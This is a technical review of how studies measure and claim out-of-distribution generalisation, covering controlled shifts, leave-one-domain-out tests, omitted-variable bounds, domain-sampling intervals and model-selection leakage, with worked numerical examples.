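In one experiment, classifiers had to tell cats from dogs. The test set was always the same 129 photographs of dogs with shelves. Each training set had 400 photographs, in which the cats were always with sofas and beds and only the dogs' context varied. With ordinary training (ERM), accuracy was 84.4% when the training dogs were with cabinets and beds ($d=0.44$), 60.5% with bags and boxes ($d=0.71$), 35.7% with benches and bikes ($d=1.12$), and 24.0% with boats and surfboards ($d=1.43$).

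Liang and Zou ran four such tasks with ERM and four OOD generalisation methods. In 19 of the 20 combinations of task and method, accuracy fell at every step away from the test context. Researchers can compute the order of these steps for natural images before testing, and it nearly always matched the order of accuracy loss.

The relation between distance and accuracy holds only within a task. At almost the same distance as the dogs with boats ($d=1.42$), ERM still recognised 70.2% of the trucks in a task with buses and trucks. Moving the training dogs further away changed the context, but it also strengthened a spurious correlation. ERM recognised only 24.0% of the dogs, when guessing would have got half of them right, so it had learned something misleading. The cats in training were indoors, and the dogs with boats and surfboards were mostly outdoors, so the classifier had learned to treat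 a room as a sign of a cat.

The comparison between methods is less clear than the fall in accuracy:

| Task | ERM, smallest $d$ | Best other method, smallest $d$ | ERM, largest $d$ | Best other method, largest $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 84.4 | 83.7 | 24.0 | 34.1 |
| Bus or truck | 95.0 | 94.4 | 60.9 | 66.5 |
| Elephant or horse | 96.4 | 94.3 | 72.9 | 77.9 |
| Bowl or cup | 88.8 | 88.3 | 27.6 | 40.4 |

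ERM did best at the smallest distance in all four tasks, but its lead was only one to three images in each, on test sets of 129 to 375 images. The consistency of that lead is still some evidence of a real advantage, as is ERM's larger lead of 6.3 points in a ten-class version of the dog task. At the largest distance, the four other methods averaged 2 to 7 points higher than ERM, though no single method was best in every task. A benchmark could therefore favour ERM if it included only small shifts, or the other methods if it included only large ones.

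In a second design, Liang and Zou kept the contexts the same and changed only their proportions. Most training cats were indoors and most training dogs were outdoors. Outdoor cats and indoor dogs made up 12%, 6% or 1% of the 1,700 training photographs, and ERM's accuracy on its worst group was 71.5%, 70.1% and 56.2%, respectively. The experimenter sets the strength of the spurious correlation directly, as with colour in Colored MNIST.

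Both designs arrange real photographs into artificial training sets. Few people would collect pictures of dogs only with boats, and Liang and Zou say that a dataset of only indoor dogs would be rare. The networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs. ImageNet is public, so researchers could count the contexts in it, but the distance $d$ does not account for them.

### Images from a generator

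Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, gain more control by giving up real photographs. They used an image generator that turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture of a requested class. By drawing the training and test codes from different regions, they could decide how far the two sets of images overlapped. They define the intensity of a shift as

$$\mathcal{I} = 1 - \frac{|\operatorname{supp}(p_{\text{train}}) \cap \operatorname{supp}(p_{\text{shift}})|}{|\operatorname{supp}(p_{\text{shift}})|},$$

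which is the share of the test support that lies outside the training support. In one version, the training codes come from half of a sphere and the test codes from another half, turned by an angle $\theta$. Two such halves overlap by a share of $1-\theta/180°$, so the intensity is $\theta/180°$.

The images resembled those in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and people would hardly notice the shift. The classifiers' accuracy still fell steadily as the intensity rose. The drop was roughly proportional to the average distance from each test image to the most similar training image. Doubling the number of training images from the same region made almost no difference. A network trained on codes from the whole sphere lost no accuracy, which rules out the explanation that the shifted images were simply harder.

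The intensity is not a good guide to the size of a shift because, as Friedman and Chowers acknowledge, it ignores where within the support the probability lies. Their recipe places each training code halfway between a random direction and a fixed one. For the CIFAR-10-like images, the codes have 3,072 dimensions, where a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to any fixed one, so nearly all the training codes lie within two degrees of 45° from the fixed direction. If we turn that direction by 30°, nearly all the new codes lie about 52° from the old one. The formal overlap between the supports is still 83%, but hardly any test codes fall where the training codes did. The shifts can still be ordered by angle.

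Friedman and Chowers also assume that the labelling rule stays the same, which requires the generator to produce a recognisable cat from an unusual code, and it sometimes fails to. In another version, which spreads the codes further out, the most extreme ImageNet-like images had such strong artefacts that the researchers usually left them out. A region of latent codes also doesn't correspond to a known change in the world, so a hospital that buys a new scanner can't work out which angle represents that change.

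Altering existing test images, as in ImageNet-C, gives a shift that is easier to interpret. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, used altered CIFAR-10 images to study whether one can predict which trained network will perform best under the shift. They compared networks that differed in one training setting at a time, so they controlled the models as well as the shift. For each network, they calculated many quantities from the original data, such as sharpness, which is how much the error rises when the network's weights change slightly.

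Quantities that predicted the ordinary gap between training and test accuracy didn't reliably predict the gap on altered images. Nakai and colleagues also used each quantity to choose a network with a small gap, and scored the choice from 0 for the best network to 1 for the worst. The best quantity, a form of sharpness, had an average score of 0.13, compared with 0.18 for accuracy on unaltered validation images and 0.39 for a random choice. The difference between 0.13 and 0.18 is well within the uncertainty. A network with a small gap can still have low accuracy. Nakai and colleagues don't extend their results to natural shifts.

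### Leaving out one dataset at a time

When the available data come from many sources, researchers can train on all but one and test on the one they left out. With Blitzer and colleagues' reviews, for instance, we could train on books, DVDs and electronics and test on kitchen appliances, then rotate. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. (Two of the datasets used the same system prompts, and Fomin merged them for this test, which left 17 to hold out.)

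In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and test, the main classifier had an AUC of 0.996. When each dataset was tested after being left out of training, the AUC was 0.912. Classifiers built on three other language models also did worse on datasets left out of training, and the gaps ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

For six datasets, Fomin also compared a classifier trained on other prompts from the same dataset with one that wasn't. This is close to a target drop, because both classifiers are tested on prompts from the same source, though not on exactly the same sample. On one dataset, accuracy was 94.5% when the dataset was included in training and 69.1% when it wasn't. On another, it was 97.9% with the dataset and 96.7% without it.

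Nobody could have ranked those two datasets beforehand. The design controls only which dataset is held out, so everything that distinguishes that dataset changes at once. The advantage is that the test data are as people collected them, and the average covers many shifts instead of one. That average still depends on which datasets were chosen and, as Fomin notes, will understate the gap in deployment if they were collected in similar ways.

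### Allowing for what nobody measured

All these designs leave some variables unmeasured. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) calculate how much error these variables could cause in an estimate, rather than trying to hold them fixed.

The starting point is a common way to estimate a model's loss in a new domain without labels. We give more weight to the labelled source reviews that look like target reviews, and average the loss with these weights. But we can compare reviews only by the features we have. Some variables, such as what the writer intended, aren't in the text at all, and others get lost when a program turns the text into numbers. If $\hat L$ is the estimate we would get from unlimited data and $L$ the true loss, then

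$$|\hat L - L| \le \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu.$$

The data determine two of these factors. $\sigma$ measures how widely the losses scatter around the values predicted from the known features, and $\nu$ is the root mean square of the weights, which is 1 if no reweighting is needed. The other three describe the missing variables. $C_Y$ is larger if they would explain more of the scatter, $C_D$ is larger if they would change the weights more, and $\rho$ reflects how closely the two effects are correlated.

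Suppose we estimate that a book classifier has an error rate of 15% on kitchen reviews, with $\sigma = 0.35$ and $\nu = 1.4$. The true error rate could be as high as 20% if $\rho C_Y C_D$ is 0.1, or 30% if it is 0.3. We can't determine from the data which value is right. Lin and colleagues suggest setting a benchmark by hiding a feature we do have and seeing how much it would have mattered. This is reasonable if the missing variables are no more important than the hidden one.

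Lin and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4.1 with a set of competition maths problems and two altered versions of it. One version changed only surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic of the solution. Adjusting for the known features alone overestimated the scores on both, especially on the version with new logic. They then used the true scores to calculate how strong the missing variables would have to be to explain the discrepancy, and found that they would have to be much stronger for the version with new logic. This calculation attributes the whole discrepancy to missing variables, but some of it could come from a failure of the method's assumptions. The method assumes that the link between inputs and losses is the same in both domains once every variable is included, and that nothing in the target is impossible in the source. The second assumption is doubtful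 for books and blenders.

A model can also be trained against the worst case that the bound allows. Lin and colleagues tested this on reviews with artificial labels, where they could deliberately hide features, and it helped more when they hid more. On two real datasets, it helped at first but did harm as they assumed stronger missing variables. They needed target labels to find the best value of $\rho C_Y C_D$, which was about 0.8 for one dataset and 0.06 for the other.

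### How much control each design recovers

The table compares these designs against the four conditions for control. Maximum compound divergence splits of generated questions come closer to meeting all four. Filtering the pretraining data, as with LAION-Natural, can restore the fourth condition if the model is small enough to retrain.

| Design | A variable to set | Other variables fixed | Order known before testing | Training data known |
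|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-splitting one collection | Any measured attribute | Source and format, and other attributes only if matched | Yes, if the attribute is a number | Yes for models trained from scratch, otherwise only the fine-tuning data |
| Fixed test set, varied training contexts | Context of the training photographs | Test set and amount of training data, but not the link between context and class | Within one task | In principle, since ImageNet is public |
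| Generated images | Region of latent codes | Labelling rule, by assumption | Within one type of shift | Yes, for classifiers trained from scratch |
| Altered test images | Kind and level of alteration | Original images and training data | Usually, within one kind | Yes, for networks trained only on CIFAR-10 |
| Leaving out whole datasets | Which dataset is missing | The remaining datasets and the training method | No | Not the language model's pretraining data |
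| Bounds for omitted variables | Only the assumed strength of the missing variables | No, but the bound allows for the differences | No | Not required, and unknown for GPT-4.1 |

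## What a study may claim about generalisation

Suppose researchers train a sentiment classifier on book reviews, test it on reviews of other products, and report that it "generalises to new domains". They could be claiming any of several things, each of which needs different evidence. In the table, $a_D$ is the classifier's accuracy in domain $D$, and $t$ is the accuracy that counts as good enough.

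| Claim | In symbols | Evidence it needs | Controlled tests | Natural tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure: it does badly somewhere | $a_D < t$ for some $D$ | One well-measured test set | Yes | Yes |
| Trend: it gets worse as a variable $s$ rises | $a$ falls as $s$ rises, all else fixed | Several known settings of $s$, with the other relevant variables fixed | Yes | Rarely |
| Average: it does well on average | $\mathbb{E}_{D \sim P}[a_D] \ge t$ | A random sample of domains from a stated population $P$ | Only for the population that the generator defines | Yes, if somebody samples the domains |
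| Every domain: it always does well | $a_D \ge t$ for all $D$ in a class $\mathcal{G}$ | A test of every domain in $\mathcal{G}$, or an assumption that links tested domains to untested ones | If $\mathcal{G}$ is small enough to test in full | Only if $\mathcal{G}$ is a short list |

Failure claims are the easiest to support. If the classifier gets 61% of 2,000 garden-tool reviews right, the 95% interval for its accuracy on such reviews runs from about 59% to 63%, so the researchers can safely say that it scores below 65% on them. They don't have to pick the domain at random. They can even search for the worst one, as long as they measure the final score on reviews they didn't use in the search, but they can't infer from that search how common such failures are. They also need the target drop before they attribute the low score to the training domain, since garden-tool reviews may be hard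 for any classifier.

### Difficulty under the name of shift

A trend claim is about the variable the experimenter changed, but researchers sometimes give that variable too broad a name. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, studied the last hidden state of language models, the list of numbers from which a model computes its next token. They call the list sparse when a few large numbers dominate it. One of their measures of sparsity is top-10% energy, the share of the total activation energy in the largest tenth of the numbers.

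They made the input harder in four ways:

- **Harder problems:** MATH-500 has 500 maths problems that annotators sorted into five levels.
- **More answer choices:** the researchers added wrong options to multiple-choice questions, going from 10 options to 15 and 20.
- **Conflicting knowledge:** some passages contradicted what the model had learned in training.
- **Longer contexts:** the text ran from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

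The hidden state became sparser each time. On MATH-500, top-10% energy and accuracy had a correlation of −0.915 for one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

None of these four variables measures how far an input lies from the training data. A competition problem can be hard even for a model that has trained on thousands like it, and an easy sum can be new to the model. Jin and colleagues say difficulty is "quantified as the degree of out-of-distribution (OOD) shift", which treats difficulty and distance from the training data as one quantity. Questions with 20 options may well be both harder and rarer in training than questions with 10, but the experiment can't separate these effects. The extra options also lengthen the prompt, and length is another of the four variables.

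One experiment does involve a known shift, because the researchers trained small Transformers from scratch on an artificial set of facts and rules. They then tested the networks on memorised facts, familiar kinds of rule combination and out-of-distribution combinations. For the largest network, after 2,500 training steps, accuracy was 81%, 63% and 38% respectively, and top-10% energy was 45.7%, 45.9% and 46.2%. The differences in energy are small, but the out-of-distribution set had the highest value at all seven checkpoints in the published table, including those of the smaller networks. To test whether novelty or difficulty caused this, the researchers could train a second network on data that also includes those combinations and see whether the extra sparsity disappears.

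Their explanation is that training makes the representation of familiar inputs denser, while unfamiliar inputs stay sparse. The training curve only partly fits this. On a fixed set of training examples, top-5% energy rose from 27.5% to nearly 32% early in training, then fell back to 27.8%. Before training, every input was new to the network, yet the representation was about as dense as at the end.

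The paper still establishes a consistent relation between sparsity and several kinds of difficulty, which may help in choosing worked examples. When Jin and colleagues chose examples whose sparsity matched that of the question, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of MATH-500, compared with 75.2% under another selection method, a difference of seven problems. Their statement that "the harder the task, the sparser the last hidden state" describes the main experiments better than the paper's title does.

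### Domains are the sample

To support an average claim, researchers need to count domains rather than examples. Suppose they test the book classifier on 2,000 reviews from each of five other domains, and its accuracies are 82%, 74%, 88%, 61% and 79%. The mean is 76.8% and the standard deviation between domains is 10.18 points. With five domains, the 95% interval uses the $t$ distribution with 4 degrees of freedom:

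$$76.8 \pm 2.776 \times \frac{10.18}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 76.8 \pm 12.6.$$

If they pool all 10,000 reviews instead, they get

$$76.8 \pm 100 \times 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.768 \times 0.232}{10{,}000}} \approx 76.8 \pm 0.8.$$

The narrow interval correctly estimates the uncertainty in how the classifier would do on more reviews from the same five domains in equal shares. It does not account for the choice of domains, and another five could have given quite different scores.

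Even unlimited reviews from each domain would barely narrow the wide interval, leaving it at about ±12.6, because nearly all the variation is between domains. With 20 domains and the same spread, the interval would shrink to about ±4.8.

The interval is also for the mean, and a company usually wants to know about the next domain it will enter. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed across domains, a 95% prediction interval for one new domain is

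$$76.8 \pm 2.776 \times 10.18 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac15} \approx 76.8 \pm 31.$$

The next score could therefore be as low as 46%, which is worse than guessing on a balanced test.

All these intervals except the pooled one assume that researchers drew the five domains at random from a stated population, such as the product categories on one website. Researchers seldom choose domains this way. PACS, for example, consists of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and it is hard to name a population from which these four are a random draw. If researchers used whichever domains had data available, the formula still produces an interval, but nobody can say which population's mean it is meant to contain. Researchers also cannot solve this problem by assuming that domains behave alike, because partial correlations between OOD scores showed no clear trend.

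The right unit also depends on the claim. If a study uses five categories from one website, its sample size is five for a claim about that website's categories, but one for a claim about review websites in general.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* shows what a few domains can and can't settle. In it, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compare nine training methods for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. One task is to diagnose faults in motors from vibration and sound. The motors run under four operating conditions, and the researchers hold out one at a time. These are the accuracies, in percent, for ordinary training (ERM) and for MOOSA, the method with the highest mean:

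| Held-out condition | ERM | MOOSA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.25 | 51.08 | 8.83 |
| 2 | 83.92 | 93.00 | 9.08 |
| 3 | 76.25 | 84.92 | 8.67 |
| 4 | 77.17 | 83.92 | 6.75 |
| Mean | 69.90 | 78.23 | 8.33 |

Four domains can be enough to compare two methods, even when they are far too few to show how well either one works. If we treat the domains as a random sample, the interval for ERM's mean accuracy is about ±30 points. The interval for the difference between the methods is only ±1.7 points, because a domain that is hard for one is hard for the other.

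Even ±1.7 is too narrow, because any two of the four training sets share two of their three conditions, so the scores aren't independent. Choosing MOOSA because it ranked first also biases its score upward a little. Each row tests a newly trained network, so the result applies to the training method, not to any single network a factory could install.

The advantage may not extend to other tasks either. For sentiment analysis, MOOSA's lead over ERM was less than one point. Another method, MBCD, was the best of the nine at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, and the worst at diagnosing motors. Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on 95 cross-domain tasks. They conclude that specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM and that no method is consistently best. But the tasks reuse 13 domains from three fields, so the sample for a claim about such methods in general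 is closer to three than to 95.

### Most domains and every domain

A low average error can hide complete failure in some domains. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) give the example of a classifier that is always right in three-quarters of domains and always wrong in the rest, so its average error is 25%. They also compare a classifier that has 30% error in every domain with one that has no errors in half the domains and 50% error in the other half. Ordinary training would select the second because its average error is lower, even though it is no better than guessing in half the domains.

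They therefore study a claim that lies between "on average" and "in every domain". A classifier $h$ should have an error of at most $\tau$ in nearly all domains drawn from the population $P$:

$$\Pr_{D \sim P}\big[\mathrm{err}_D(h) \le \tau\big] \ge 1 - \gamma.$$

For a finished classifier, researchers can test this by counting. If it passes in all of $n$ randomly drawn domains, then with 95% confidence it fails in at most a share $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ of the population. That is 45% for 5 domains, 14% for 20 and 5% for 59. (This assumes enough labelled examples in each domain to tell a pass from a failure.)

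More domains are necessary if the researchers also used them to train the classifier, because a flexible learner can find something that works in the domains it has seen and nowhere else. Dwork and colleagues measure this flexibility with the domain shattering dimension $g$. It is the largest number of domains for which, however we divide them into two groups, some available classifier does well in one group and badly in the other. They analyse a learner that picks the classifier with the smallest worst-case error over $n$ training domains. If some available classifier does well enough everywhere, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share of bad domains is at most of order

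$$\frac{g \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for a slightly extended family of domains, so a cleverer learner can't do much better in general. The bound shrinks as the number of domains grows, however many examples each domain contains.

A claim about every domain can't rest on random sampling, since a sample can miss a rare domain. In SCAN, an experimenter can test all 20,910 commands, but nobody can list every kind of review, so researchers would need a guarantee that covers domains they haven't seen. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) examines what guarantee is possible when an adversary may choose both the source domains and the target. Its motivating case is a diagnostic tool that learns from large, well-funded hospitals and must then work for rural patients.

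Without assumptions that link the populations, they explain, an absolute guarantee is impossible. If all the hospitals have identical patients and the rural patients are very different, the hospital data can't show which classifier will work for them. They offer a competitive guarantee instead. Let $\mathcal{F}_\beta$ be the set of classifiers, out of those available, whose error is at most $\beta$ in every source domain. With high probability, the learned classifier $\hat f$ satisfies

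$$\mathrm{err}_{D'}(\hat f) \le \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_\beta} \mathrm{err}_{D'}(f) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every target domain } D'.$$

In words, it does at most slightly worse than the worst classifier that the source data failed to rule out. An invented example with three classifiers shows how much this promises. The entries are error rates in percent, and $\beta$ is 10%:

| Classifier | Books | DVDs | Hotels | Airlines (target) |
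|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 12 | 20 |

With only book reviews as a source, all three classifiers pass, so the guarantee for airline reviews is 40% plus $\varepsilon$. Adding DVD reviews rules out classifier 3, but the guarantee stays at 40%. Adding hotel reviews instead leaves only classifier 1, and the guarantee becomes 9%. A new source domain helps when it rules out classifiers that would fail on the target, but ten more domains that resemble books might rule out none of them.

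We can calculate these guarantees only because the table includes the airline column. Researchers without airline labels know that the inequality holds, but not whether its right-hand side is 9% or 40%. They can use the theorem to learn as well as the source data allow, but not to work out an accuracy to report for an unseen domain.

The guarantee can also require a lot of data. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the available classifiers, the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. In the worst case, with $k$ source domains, the number of labelled examples needed grows like $kd$. Dwork and colleagues show that it grows only like $d/\gamma$ if the comparison also includes classifiers that fail in a share $\gamma$ of the sources. With $\gamma = 1\%$, this reduces the number of examples about tenfold for 1,000 hospitals but not at all for 100 (ignoring constants and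 logarithms). Including these classifiers weakens the guarantee, because the larger set may have a worse member.

A small labelled sample from the target doesn't reduce the worst-case number of source examples needed until it is nearly large enough to learn from by itself. The 400 labelled reviews mentioned earlier can still measure a classifier's accuracy fairly well, because measuring one finished classifier takes far fewer labels than choosing a good one from a large class.

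### How the target leaks into the choice of model

A domain is a fair test of generalisation to unseen domains only if nobody used it to choose the model. Training involves many choices, such as the learning rate and when to stop, and researchers usually try several settings and keep the best. In the paper that introduced DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three ways of choosing:

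- **Training-domain validation** picks the settings that do best on held-back data from the training domains. It assumes that the test domain is similar to them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** holds out each training domain in turn and picks the settings with the best average on the held-out domains. It assumes that training and test domains come from one population.
- **Oracle selection** picks the settings that do best on data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark a method for unseen domains.

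They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets. The table compares ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every training domain:

| Selection | ERM, average of seven datasets | IRM, average of seven datasets | ERM on Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
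| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM beats ordinary training (ERM) on average only with oracle selection, and that lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Two papers could therefore draw opposite conclusions about whether IRM beats ERM from the same trained networks, depending on whether they used the oracle. With any one selection method, none of the eight alternatives beats ERM's average by more than a point.

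Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected settings on one part of the test domain and took the final score on another, so the gain from the oracle isn't just luck from reusing test images. The chosen settings did suit that domain better. The score is therefore a fair estimate for a user who can tune on labels from the target domain, but not for one who has no such labels.

Oracle selection raises accuracy less when one choice has to serve several test domains. Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured this in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) on NICO++, a dataset of photographs of objects in different surroundings. On photographs with grass, outdoor and water settings, training-domain validation gave an average accuracy of 74.28%. Using the oracle separately for each domain gave 75.54%, a leak of 1.26 points. The leak was 0.72 points when one choice had to serve all three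 domains. In another group of three domains, it fell from 0.49 to 0.10 points.

These leaks look small, but researchers use these benchmarks to detect small differences between methods. A rule against oracle selection may not remove the leak completely. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers also choose which range of settings to search, and may have learned from earlier test results which range works.

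Pretraining can also give a model information about the target domain. Many of these studies start from a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and some of the test domains also consist of photographs. On Office-Home, which contains images of household objects in four styles, retraining only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for retraining the whole network. Much of the test accuracy therefore came from ImageNet rather than from the training domains. When the network was pretrained on images without labels, retraining only the last layer gave 43.4%, compared with 57.3% for retraining the whole network.

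Yu and colleagues then re-ranked ten methods using the unlabelled pretraining and, for the two largest datasets, two test domains at a time. RSC rose from seventh to second, and Fishr fell from third to eighth. Since the protocol changed in two ways, we can't tell which change affected the rankings. Some of the changes in rank also mean little, as Fishr's new average was only 0.3 points below ERM's.

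### Writing the claim down

The authors of a study know which domains they tried and how they chose the model, but readers know only what the paper tells them. Hupkes and colleagues designed an "evaluation card" for this purpose, based on the five axes of their GenBench taxonomy. For the book-review study, it might look like this:

| Axis | Options | Book-review study |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical use, comparison with people, whether the model learned the intended task, or fairness | Practical use |
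| Type of generalisation | Compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, or robustness | Across domains |
| Type of shift | Covariate, label, full, or assumed | Covariate, by their convention for a change of domain |
| Source of shift | Natural, natural data with an artificial split, partly generated, or fully generated | Natural |
| Locus of shift (the stages between which the data change) | Training and test, fine-tuning and test, pretraining and training, or pretraining and test | Fine-tuning and test, with pretraining data unknown |

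The card makes it easier to see when a study's evidence doesn't match its question. Among the 619 experiments that Hupkes and colleagues reviewed, more than 20% of those with a practical motivation used natural data with an artificial split or fully generated data. Such data can be the right choice for testing a trend, but they don't show how well a model will work for its users. Hupkes and colleagues also found very few studies that directly compared results from different sources of shift.

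A reader needs more than the five axes to judge an average claim. The report should also state the number of domains, how the researchers chose them, the score in each one, the reference score used to calculate any drop, and the data used to select the model. For a trend claim, it should name the variable that changed and list what stayed fixed.

With the five accuracies from before, an overbroad claim might read:

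> Our sentiment classifier generalises to unseen domains, with an accuracy of 76.8% ± 0.8.

Suppose the researchers had drawn the five domains at random from several hundred product categories on one website, and had looked at the test scores only once. They could then write:

> We fine-tuned a pretrained language model on book reviews. We then drew five other product categories at random from the same website and tested the model on 2,000 reviews from each. Accuracy was 82%, 74%, 88%, 61% and 79%. The mean was 76.8%, with a 95% interval of 64% to 89% for the average over the website's categories. We chose all training settings using only book reviews. The pretraining data may have included reviews from any of these categories.

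If the researchers had picked the five categories because the data were easy to get, they would have to delete the interval and the words "drawn at random". They could still report the five scores, including the 61%, which shows that the classifier does poorly in at least one category.
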